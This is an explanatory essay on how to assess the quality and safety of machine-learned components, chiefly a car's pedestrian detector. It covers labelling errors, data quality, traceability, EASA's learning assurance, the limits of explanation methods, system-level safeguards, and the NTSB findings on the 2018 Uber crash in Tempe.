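The even set is more useful. A team that knows how much of its customers' driving happens in fog can weight the results from the even set to recover the 0.02%. A representative set of 60,000 images would contain only 600 with fog, about five for each of the 120 combinations that include it, and weighting can't make up for having so few images.

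### Wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. Removing or correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked on these benchmarks.

That result is somewhat reassuring for a researcher choosing between two models, but a carmaker has to meet an absolute limit, and 3.3% is 33 times the limit of 0.1%. Suppose annotators overlook 15 half-hidden people in a set of test recordings. The detector finds everyone in the other 2,995 encounters and passes the test. If it missed 6 of the 15 overlooked people, its real miss rate is 6 in 3,010, about twice the limit.

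Labelling errors can also make a good detector fail. If an annotator labels a statue as a pedestrian and the detector correctly ignores it, the test counts a miss, which fails the detector if the test allows none. Engineers can inspect every miss and correct the bad labels, but this alone removes only the errors that count against the detector. They also need to check recordings in which neither the annotators nor the detector reported anybody, because both may have missed someone.

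The way people settle on a label matters too. Hawkins and colleagues report a study of retinal images in which one model's errors fell by 30% when the researchers replaced labels from a majority vote of three specialists with labels from the same specialists after they had resolved their disagreements.

The missing definition of a pedestrian becomes a problem again when somebody has to write instructions for annotating street scenes. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about such instructions, which they call annotation requirements. In one example, it was unclear whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. A quality expert told them that unambiguous requirements are impossible because "images are inherently ambiguous". Gaps in the treatment of rare or unclear cases came up in 16 of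 the 19 interviews.

The interviews also suggest that tight budgets and haste lead to worse labels. One participant said that manual checks had been cut from 10% to 5% of the annotations. Others said that annotators skipped difficult cases to meet quotas, and that some teams could annotate only a fifth of the data they had collected. According to one data scientist, fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. These are recollections, and the researchers did not measure how much worse any detector became. They chose participants for their expertise, so less experienced teams may have more trouble.

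Researchers have studied this difficulty since at least 2021. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) draws on interviews with 19 people at five companies, including three carmakers and an annotation firm, held between December 2021 and April 2022. Habibullah (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked people in the Swedish car industry how requirements on a function relate to requirements on its data and labels. Saeeda and colleagues cite earlier work that found gaps in how that industry specifies data, and their own interviews, from September 2024 to February 2025, suggest that the gaps remain.

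Automation may reduce labelling effort. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work in which a general-purpose model that outlines objects in images cut manual effort by 33% to 36%, with nearly the same accuracy as manual labelling. The interviewees wanted such tools to assist annotators without replacing them. Keeping annotators involved is particularly important for test data, because a learned model that labels the data and the model being tested may both overlook the same people, and the test would then count their agreement as success.

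### Whether data quality belongs to the component

Researchers disagree about where to put data quality in a quality model. Kelly and colleagues place it in their product model, next to characteristics such as reliability, because the quality and safety of an AI system depend heavily on its data.

Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), mostly from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, leave data quality out of their *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, which is meant to list qualities that developers can test on the component itself. They consider data quality very important, and some practitioners in their survey named it as a challenge, but they think it needs a separate model, which they plan to develop next.

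Siebert and colleagues take a middle position. Their quality model covers the whole system and assigns each quality to the object it describes, such as correctness to the trained model and representativeness to the data.

Hawkins and colleagues use data quality to support a claim about the component. In their safety argument, the data must be good enough to make it possible for the detector to meet its safety requirements, but they cannot guarantee that it will.

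These views lead to different conclusions in a hard case. Suppose a supplier trains a pedestrian detector on images with one wrong label in twelve and hardly any examples of rain. The detector still does well in every test, including 2,995 encounters without a failure on carefully labelled test data that the developers never saw.

In Kelly and colleagues' view, the product has a defect. But a second supplier could use excellent data and happen to arrive at exactly the same weights. Oddly, the first product would then score worse than the second, even though cars with either detector would brake identically in every encounter. Poor data usually produce poor detectors because detectors depend heavily on data, but this does not make the data a property of the detector.

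The two detectors rightly score the same on the list of Lewis and colleagues. But a team that uses only this list has nowhere to record the bad labels, so the warning they give is easy to lose. Siebert and colleagues would record both the good model and the poor data. They do not say what to conclude from the two together, because they leave combining the scores to later work.

The warning matters because no test is conclusive. Suppose every detector is either good, missing 1 encounter in 10,000, or bad, missing slightly more than 1 in 1,000. A good detector has about a 74% chance of getting through the test's 2,995 encounters without a miss, and a bad one has just under a 5% chance. If experience shows that 80% of detectors trained on carefully prepared data are good, one that passes has about a 98% chance of being good. If only 10% of detectors trained on carelessly prepared data are good,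 one that passes has about a 62% chance. The carmaker should therefore have less confidence in a detector trained on carelessly prepared data, even if it passes the same test.

These percentages are invented, and few teams would know the real ones, but the calculation shows that a team can make up for poor training data with more testing. A clean run twice as long would raise the 62% to about 96%, but only for the conditions in the test. Because the training data lack rain, the team knows to test more in rain.

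Good results in every test mean little if the test data are poor. The quality of test data is part of test validity, and good training data cannot make up for poor test data.

For a detector that never changes, data quality is therefore best treated as a set of dimensions of the dataset, which is separate from the detector, and as evidence about the detector. Kelly and colleagues have a stronger case when the supplier keeps retraining. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop in which carmakers collect their cars' errors, correct the labels, retrain the model and redeploy it. The dataset then outlasts each version of the detector. If the first version turned out well despite poor data, the supplier has no reason to expect the same of the second, so the carmaker may reasonably demand better data even though the current detector has passed every test.

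## Traceability and explainability: whether decisions and evidence can be followed

Before a carmaker can demand better data for the next version of a detector, it has to know which data went into the current one. That takes traceability, the ability to follow recorded links between hazards, requirements, data, model versions, test results and events in use. People often run it together with three neighbouring qualities:

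- Explainability is how well people can get reasons for an output in terms they understand, such as "the detector reported a person because of this shape near the kerb".
- Interpretability is how well people can understand the model's inner workings, which for the detector means its weights.
- Transparency is what the developer discloses, and to whom.

A detector with millions of weights is hardly interpretable, even if complete records make it traceable. A short set of decision rules is interpretable, but it isn't traceable if there is no record of who wrote it or why. If a supplier keeps excellent records but doesn't share them, it can trace its detector but the carmaker cannot. Many explanation tools give reasons for an output without making the weights easier to understand.

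Traceability, like the quality of training data, does not depend on the model's weights. If two suppliers deliver identical detectors but only one kept records, the detectors are equally interpretable but only one is traceable.

People need different explanations depending on their role. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines explainability in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates the pilots and controllers who use a system from the developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators who study it. Pilots want to anticipate what the system will do, while investigators want to find causes and have more time to do so. In a car, for example, a driver can't read an explanation in the last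 second and a half before a collision, but an investigator can spend months on the images from that moment.

### Tracing a missed pedestrian

Suppose the carmaker in the running example kept every link from the hazard to the road:

| Link | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian in its path |
| Safety requirement | The car brakes in time for pedestrians in its path |
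| Component requirement | The detector misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000 |
| Data requirement | Night images of people at every braking distance, including people between street lamps |
| Dataset version | D14: 410,000 labelled images, with the place, date and annotator of each |
| Training run | R52: dataset D14, the training code, its settings and its random seed |
| Model version | M52: the weights that R52 produced |
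| Test result | M52 missed nobody in 3,100 recorded encounters |
| Deployed version | Software release 8.2, with M52 converted to run on the car's chip, in 40,000 cars |
| Event in use | Time, place, release number, camera images, detector outputs and braking commands |

One night a car running release 8.2 hits a woman who is pushing a bicycle across the road between two street lamps. An investigator who starts from the last row and works upwards can answer several questions:

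- Which part failed? The log shows that the detector reported nobody until 0.3 seconds before the impact, and that the braking code then requested full braking, as it should. The failure was in the detector.
- Had the carmaker tested this model? Release 8.2 contains M52, and the test result belongs to M52.
- Did the test cover people like her? Only 2 of the 3,100 encounters involved someone pushing a bicycle, both in daylight.
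- Did the training data? D14 has 26 night images of people pushing bicycles, none of them between street lamps.
- Did anyone ask for such images? The data requirement covers darkness, distance and street lamps but does not mention bicycles, so the gap began there and not with the people who collected the images.
- Which other cars are at risk? All 40,000 with release 8.2.

We cannot tell from the records why M52 missed her. The shortage of bicycle images is a plausible cause, but the records show only what went into the training, not which parts of it mattered. D14 may have just as few night images of people with prams, and M52 may still detect them reliably.

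The investigator can narrow this down by experiment. One method is to replay the images from the accident with the bicycle edited out. If M52 then detects the woman, the bicycle contributed to the miss, at least in that scene. Another method is to retrain with more bicycle images. One new model that detects her is weak evidence, because training starts from random weights and a second run on the old data might also have produced a model that detects her. But if ten runs on the old data all miss her and ten runs on the enlarged data all detect her, the shortage of images is very probably the cause. This comparison requires the dataset version, code and settings from the chain, so traceability also matters for questions that investigators cannot answer directly from the records.

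One accident also cannot show whether the detector broke its requirement, because a limit of 1 in 1,000 permits some misses. If each of the 40,000 cars has five encounters a year, a detector exactly at the limit misses 200 people a year. To find the true rate, the carmaker would also have to count the misses that caused no accident because the driver braked. The log may contain nothing useful about those, since the detector did not detect anyone. EASA asks for recordings both to support accident investigations and to monitor safety continuously, and in the car, continuous monitoring is much harder to support.

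A detector can be fully traceable and still perform very badly. The records would be just as complete if M52 had missed 300 people in the test and the carmaker had released it anyway. Traceability would then help outsiders find out who made that decision, if the carmaker or the law lets them see the records.

### Why aviation's tracing rules fail at the weights

Aviation software rules require tracing in both directions between requirements and code. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it to show that nothing is missing. They also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, because code without one may do something that nobody wanted.

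SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies writing an aviation standard for machine learning, describes where traceability fails. The existing rules assume that people design software for other people to read, and that its source code traces to functional requirements. In a learned component, the machine develops the low-level design, which does not trace directly to any functional need.

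The code of a neural network can easily satisfy the old rules. The program that runs the detector mostly multiplies and adds, and an engineer can trace every line to a requirement to calculate the network's output. But everything the detector has learned about pedestrians is in the weights, which the program treats as data.

An engineer could record that all the weights trace to the requirement to miss at most 1 encounter in 1,000. The entry would look complete, but it would fit the weights from a failed training run just as well. Tracing upwards also fails. If M52 relies partly on zebra crossings, there need not be a separate group of weights for that reliance, so a reviewer can't find it and ask who wanted it. The traceability rules therefore lose their check for unwanted behaviour.

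The space standards body ECSS similarly concluded in 2023 that its software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms but not learning systems.

### What EASA traces instead

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, a set of planned actions to show, with adequate confidence, that a team has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The result should be a component that meets its requirements and also performs well on data it has not seen. The process has nine main steps:

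1. The team records requirements for the component, its operating conditions and its data.
2. It collects, labels and prepares the data and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set.
3. It chooses the type of model, the learning algorithm and the settings, and writes down the performance it expects.
4. It trains models until one does well enough on the validation set.
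5. It measures that model on the test set and checks its stability and robustness.
6. It converts the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's hardware.
7. It tests the converted model, to show that the conversion has not damaged it.
8. It confirms that the data and the tests covered the operating conditions and that no check is missing.
9. It verifies the whole component against its requirements by conventional methods.

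Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, down from requirements to code and up again through testing. EASA draws its process as a W because the team builds and tests the model twice, once as trained and again after conversion. The second round also matters for the car, because engineers often simplify a model to fit a small chip. The 3,100 clean encounters are therefore evidence only for M52 as trained, and the converted copy in release 8.2 needs its own results.

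The team must be able to trace each dataset back to its sources, through every intermediate version, and to reproduce every operation along the way. It uses version control for the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed them, as it would for code. It also traces the component's operating conditions to those of the whole system.

Some requirements arise during development and cannot be traced to a higher-level requirement. Suppose the detector's developers shrink each image to a third of its width and height so that the chip can keep up, a step that no vehicle requirement specifies. With a camera that covers 60 degrees and records images 1,920 pixels wide, a child 1.1 metres tall and 50 metres away is then about 12 pixels tall instead of about 37. EASA calls such decisions derived requirements, and it asks the team to validate them and pass them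 to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. This is probably the scheme's most useful rule for the detector, because a choice made for processing speed may determine whether the car detects a child in time.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a guaranteed limit on how much worse the model can do in operation than it did on its training data. One classical formula, which the concept paper quotes, says that with probability at least 1 − δ

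gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. Take a million images, δ = 5% and d = 10,000, which is far too small for a modern detector. The gap could still be as large as 0.23, or 23 percentage points, which is 230 times the detector's limit of 0.1%. Bringing the gap down to 0.1% would take about 170 billion images.

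EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. Its interim answer is to use a large test set to calculate bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity. The clean run of 2,995 encounters gives a bound of this kind. Learning assurance therefore replaces the old rules' trail from requirement to code with careful records up to the start of training and statistics after it.

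### Guidance and rulemaking in October 2026

The scheme is not yet law. EASA described the 2024 paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it presents as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second notice was to follow in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but EASA's (2026) account of its AI work to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September lists only the first.

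A proposed third issue of the concept paper came out on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent.

The industry standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material is due in mid-2027. The delay matters because EASA expects to rely on industry standards for the details, including how to define the operating conditions.

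Some details may never become standard. EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project, to find concrete ways for companies to comply with learning assurance. Drawing on that project, the 2024 paper says a team has to assess the completeness of its data case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement.

### Whether safety needs explainability

EASA calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should possess. One argument for this view has five premises:

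1. However large the test, the detector will meet scenes that the test did not contain.
2. Whether it works in those scenes depends on what it relies on, such as a person's outline or a zebra crossing.
3. Two detectors can have the same test score and rely on different things.
4. Explanations show what a detector relies on.
5. Nothing else shows this well enough to keep the risk acceptable.

If all five claims are true, a safety-relevant detector has to be explainable. The first three are hard to dispute. For example, the tumour detectors that Miller and colleagues trained could match each other on familiar slides but differ widely on slides from a new hospital.

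Visual explanations of a model's decisions can be unreliable evidence of what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and generating the maps again. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when its weights are randomized. Some maps did, including those from simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A reviewer who sees a pedestrian's outline highlighted may therefore conclude that the detector looks at people, even though a network with random weights could have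 produced the same outline.

In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank explanation methods. Uninformative, noisy maps score well on it, so passing it is little evidence for a method. Randomising the upper layers also leaves strong signals from the lower layers in place, so even a faithful map should change only partly. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

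Two other results bear more directly on safety. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on misleading cues planted in the data, then checked whether explanations would expose them. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know in advance what cue to look for, and some indicated reliance on a cue that the model did not use. This undermines the best reason for wanting explanations, which is to find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably rich families of models, a class of widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They also found that once someone states a precise question, running the model many times on altered inputs, as the investigator who edited out the bicycle did, can work better.

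These findings concern explanations of models that people can't read. A team could instead choose a model that people can read. EASA notes that teams may prefer simpler models, partly because they are easier to explain, as long as they meet their performance targets. Simpler models would probably have difficulty meeting those targets when detecting pedestrians in camera images.

The fifth premise is also doubtful. A team that suspects a shortcut can test for it with pictures of pedestrians away from crossings, and a second sensor can catch some misses whatever their cause. EASA itself accepts that a team may not always be able to open the "black box" and provides for other ways to reduce the remaining risk, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "any".

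The opposing view is that tested performance is enough. SAE International and EUROCAE come close to this view when they describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", although their draft also includes controls on the development process. Missed pedestrians and needless braking cause the harm, and engineers can count both without knowing anything about the model's weights. Medicine has long worked this way. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works.

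This view holds as long as the test resembles the road and the limit is modest. A carmaker can collect the 2,995 encounters that a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires. For failures that could destroy an airliner, regulators conventionally want less than one in a billion flight hours, and by the same arithmetic a failure-free test would take about 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. Ordinary software avoids this problem by relying on rigorous development, including the tracing of code. Weights can't be assured that way, and explanation methods can't fill the gap if users can't trust them to reveal an unknown shortcut.

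Both bodies have responded by keeping learned components away from the most critical functions. Aviation grades software downwards from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B, or any that keep learning in use. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE also covers nothing above level C for aircraft. A learned component whose failure alone could kill someone, such as the pedestrian detector if nothing else in the car monitored the road, would probably not qualify under either.

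## Qualities that only the whole system has

Whether a missed pedestrian dies depends on what else the car has, such as a radar, an attentive driver or a low top speed. For this reason many safety researchers treat safety as a property of the whole system and not as a dimension of a component. The argument has three steps:

1. Harm arises only when a system acts in an environment.
2. The same component can be part of a safe system and of an unsafe one.
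3. Safety therefore belongs to the system, and a component's scores are only evidence about it.

The first step, that only the whole system can be safe or unsafe, is hard to refute. A pedestrian detector running on a desktop computer can miss every pedestrian without hurting anyone. The sepsis model only displays a score, but anyone who thinks it harmed a patient can count the nurse and the hospital's routines as part of the system. Drawing the boundary that widely keeps the claim true but hides how much each part contributes. If a detector is the only thing that can trigger the brakes and nobody is watching the road, its misses largely determine how often the car hits people.

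Suppose two cars, one travelling at 50 km/h and the other at 30 km/h, use the same detector on a street lined with parked vans. A pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of each car, and the detector reports her after 0.3 seconds. The faster car travels 4.2 metres in that time and needs another 12.5 metres to stop, so it hits her. The slower car travels 2.5 metres and needs another 4.5 metres, so it stops 8 metres away from her.

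Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, analyse a hypothetical case on a similar street. They describe the hazardous behaviour as following the lane too fast to stop in time. The cause is that the specification omits the possibility of pedestrians in hidden areas. This omission would endanger people even if the car had no learned parts. A flawless detector would not solve the problem, since it cannot detect someone behind a van. Correcting the specification still adds a requirement for the learned component, whose training data must now include labelled examples of hidden areas.

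However, the second step doesn't hold for every component. A detector that never detects people would make any car that relied on it alone unsafe. A bad score can therefore rule out a detector for all such cars, but approving it for any of them takes more than a good score.

The conclusion follows, but the "only evidence" can be strong or weak, depending on how well engineers understand the link between the score and the crashes. Nolte and colleagues describe that link as missing. ISO's PAS 8800 assumes that a team has already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle and written requirements for it, but researchers are still working on good measures of safety at that level.

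### Judging a part before the car exists

Suppliers and buyers have a practical objection to this argument, because if safety belongs only to the system, they seem to have nothing to test. A supplier may sell one detector to several carmakers and has to test it before any of their cars exist. Lewis and colleagues point out that separate teams or outside contractors often develop the model, frequently without learning the system's requirements, and that organisations also assess ready-made models for their own use.

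Rope makers have the same difficulty. They don't know who will hang from a rope, but they can test it and print a maximum load on the label. A design contract, which Kelly and colleagues applied to traffic-sign recognition, works similarly, with stated assumptions in place of the maximum load.

The contract guarantees only that documentation of the component is available, but one of its assumptions is that the firm integrating the system documents how the parts of the car interact. Even this guarantee therefore depends on information about the whole car.

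That contract says nothing about how often the component misreads a sign. An invented contract for the pedestrian detector could cover performance:

- Assumptions: the camera sits 1.2 to 1.5 metres above the road, the car travels at no more than 50 km/h, visibility is at least 60 metres, and the mix of pedestrians resembles the mix in the supplier's recordings.
- Guarantee: the detector misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000.

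The supplier can test this guarantee without a car, for example with 2,995 failure-free encounters recorded under those assumptions. The contract does not state that the detector is safe, so the carmaker then has to show that its car satisfies the assumptions and that the guarantee, together with the brakes and the rest of the car, meets the safety goal.

This answers the objection fairly well, but the assumptions can be hard to meet or check. A carmaker that mounts the camera 2.5 metres up on a lorry loses the guarantee, though it can at least measure the height. It also needs a way to detect on the road when visibility falls below 60 metres. The mix of pedestrians is harder to check. If miss rates are as uneven as those in the invented test, a car sold mainly in a district with many wheelchair users could exceed the limit even though it meets every physical assumption.

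The assumptions that neither party wrote down are the most dangerous. If all the recordings came from dry roads and nobody noticed, both firms could meet the contract and the detector could still miss people against the glare of wet asphalt.

### How the Software Engineering Institute separated the two levels

A contract needs a list of properties that a supplier can test alone. Lewis and colleagues built their model to provide that list, because ISO/IEC 25059 mixes qualities of the component with qualities of the system. Their example of a system quality is co-existence, a product's ability to work efficiently while sharing an environment and resources with other products, without harming them. The developer of a car's detector can't test this without the other programs that will run on the car's computer. But the developer can test requirements derived from co-existence, such as a limit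 on memory or on the time per image.

The team gathered 163 quality attributes and their definitions from three ISO/IEC quality models and two papers, one from the travel company Booking.com and the other from academic researchers. Four people, two with a background in software engineering and two in data science, wrote each attribute on a card and grouped the cards that had the same meaning. This produced 80 groups of one to seven cards.

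Each person then marked every group with one or more types:

- Type 1: developers can test the quality on the component.
- Type 2: the quality applies to the system but places requirements on the component.
- Type 3: the quality applies strictly to the system, and only tests of the system can assess it.

They marked 44 groups as Type 1, 65 as Type 2 and 10 as Type 3. These add up to more than 80 because 40 groups, including fairness and time behaviour, were both Type 1 and Type 2. Only four groups were Type 1 alone. By subtraction, 25 were Type 2 alone, which leaves one of the 80 groups unaccounted for.

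The four people agreed only moderately at first, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.539, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had expected this because of their different backgrounds, and they settled each disagreement by discussion. Whether a quality belongs to a component or only to the whole system is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

Only the 44 groups that developers can test on the component went forward. The team merged and redefined them as 35 attributes, then dropped trustworthiness because it is a composite of others. After further rounds, with a fifth person to help settle disagreements, 30 attributes in seven categories remained:

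| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | 4 | Testability, monitorability |
| Confidence | 3 | Functional correctness, explainability |
| Consistency | 2 | Repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | 6 | Robustness, time behaviour, reliability |
| Maintenance and evolution | 7 | Retrainability, portability |
| Responsible AI | 6 | Fairness, compliance |
| Security and privacy | 2 | Resistance, privacy |

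Scalability, or how well a service copes with more users, depends mostly on the infrastructure around the model. The component contributes by answering quickly and being easy to deploy in several copies, and the list includes both of those qualities. The team unanimously removed scalability itself, although some practitioners who later answered its survey thought it was missing.

The list is less useful for safety work because it leaves out the 25 qualities that place demands on a component but that nobody can test on the component alone. Developers can use it to learn what to test, but they still have to ask people who know the system where the requirements come from.

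The other weakness is an attribute called "health and safety risk consideration", which brings safety back into a model of components. It is the component's capability to mitigate the risk that its results pose to the health and safety of system users. Pedestrians are not users of the car, so on a literal reading a detector could do well on this attribute even if the car hits pedestrians. The only obvious way to test the attribute is to measure misses, false alarms and delays, which the list already covers under other names.

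### Human oversight, security and fairness

Human oversight is almost entirely a quality of the system because it requires a person with the authority, attention and time to step in. A detector can't provide these, but it can provide information. The institute's model covers this under monitorability, which means that the component produces data that the system or its operator can observe and act on. How early the information has to arrive depends on the person. If a driver needs three seconds to take over, a warning one second before impact comes too late, however accurate it is.

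Security is divided more evenly between the component and the whole system. Resistance, the institute's term for a component's ability to withstand malicious use, includes how the detector copes with stickers or other changes designed to fool it. Suppliers can measure this, but the results are discouraging. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that researchers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70% on RobustBench, a standard benchmark. Even the best resistance to altered images would not stop an attacker from replacing the file of weights. The car's network and its update process have to prevent that.

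Suppliers can't establish fairness on their own, because a detector with equal miss rates for different groups of pedestrians may still not protect them equally. Suppose the detector finds adults and children equally well in images. On a lorry with a high bonnet, a child close to the front may be out of the camera's view, so the lorry endangers children more than adults. The system can also make up for an unfair component. For example, a radar might pick up the metal frames of wheelchairs that the camera misses. Suppliers should therefore report miss rates by group, and the vehicle manufacturer has to work out who remains at risk.

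### Monitors, redundancy and limits on action

The system's design also determines which qualities the component needs. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes one of the most common safety measures, a monitor outside the component. The monitor checks the component's output, or the feedback from whatever the component controls, and stops the component or substitutes a safe value when it detects danger. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related, and the monitor takes over its risk rating.

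Independence between two components requires that no single cause disables both and that a failure in one does not spread to the other. A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector is not independent of it, because mud on the lens can disable both.

Monitors work best where danger is easy to recognise. If a learned program controls the pressure in a boiler, a valve can open at a fixed limit whatever the program does. In the running example, simple code in the car could cut short a long, unexplained braking manoeuvre and so limit the effect of many false alarms. Missed pedestrians are much harder to handle, because a monitor can't detect a miss unless it can find pedestrians itself. A simple monitor therefore can't easily take over the detector's main task.

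Redundancy means using several components for the same task. Morikawa and Matsubara start from a rule in ISO 26262 that treats combinations of three or more independent hardware faults as safe. They believe engineers could extend this rule to wrong outputs from three or more learned components, if the components differ enough. The components could use different inputs, such as a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, or different models and training data, prepared by different teams. Morikawa and Matsubara concede that each component may still need the care that the original risk rating requires.

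With redundant sensors, how often both miss the same person is a quality that a single supplier can't measure. The less often this happens, the more people the detector alone can be allowed to miss. The carmaker may reasonably prefer a detector that misses 3 people in 1,000, all of whom the radar finds, to one that misses 1 in 1,000 whom the radar also misses.

A system can also adjust its behaviour when a component is uncertain. The National Academies give the example of a vision system that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and approach until the view is clearer, perhaps with brighter headlights, and it should leave a wide margin around an unfamiliar object that might move. This design needs a detector with reliable uncertainty estimates. Designers then set an accuracy target by weighing the cost of collecting more data against the cost of handling errors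 elsewhere in the system.

The National Academies also want each learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and the whole system to have a detector for when it has left its operating conditions. But these detectors make errors too, particularly if they are learned. For example, a car that should not drive itself in fog will keep doing so if its detector misses the fog.

Limiting what the system can do shifts demands from one quality of its AI component to another. Suppose the carmaker limits automatic braking to 4 m/s², about half of what the car could do, because it worries about false alarms. An unnecessary stop is then less likely to cause a rear-end collision, so more false alarms are acceptable. But stopping from 50 km/h now takes about 24 metres instead of 12.5, so the detector has to find people from much further away.

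### The crash in Tempe

A limit on braking was one of several causes of the first widely reported death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in Tempe, Arizona. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and she died.

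The sensors had found her long before. The car's own records give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No predicted path, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown | Switched between standing still and moving along the left lane |
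| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. The woman was walking steadily, but after each change the system treated her as a new object with no past movement. When a classification lasted long enough, the system predicted that she would behave like other objects of that type, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The designers had not accounted for people who cross in the middle of a block.

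The system planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before the crash. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and only braking beyond the system's limits could have prevented the crash. Uber had limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³. In such an emergency the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

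The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system could not avoid the collision within its limits. It was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually.

Several component scores would have missed this fault. The system would have passed a detection test, since radar found the woman when the car was about 107 metres away and the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's braking limits. It would also have passed a night-time test, because it kept tracking her in the dark. It reported no sensor failures. Its score for unnecessary braking would have been better with the one-second delay than without it.

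A classification score would have recorded errors, because the system never labelled the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, but the score alone would not have shown how serious those errors were. If the system had remembered her earlier positions, the changing labels might have done little harm, because her path would have been clear whatever the label. A test of how steadily labels persist would have come closer to detecting the fault. But engineers would have had a reason to set a strict limit on label changes only if they knew that each change erased the record of the object's earlier positions.

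Redundancy might have saved the woman hit by Uber's self-driving Volvo. The car came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed.

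The remaining safeguard was the operator, who had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against the inattention that automation tends to produce. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and the state's weak oversight of testing.

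Uber then changed the links between the parts as well as the parts themselves. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so that Volvo's braking system could stay on.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation can't show which change mattered most, because this version removed the delay, classified her correctly and included other improvements. Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. However, its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that the delay was unnecessary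 at around 45 mph, the speed in Tempe.

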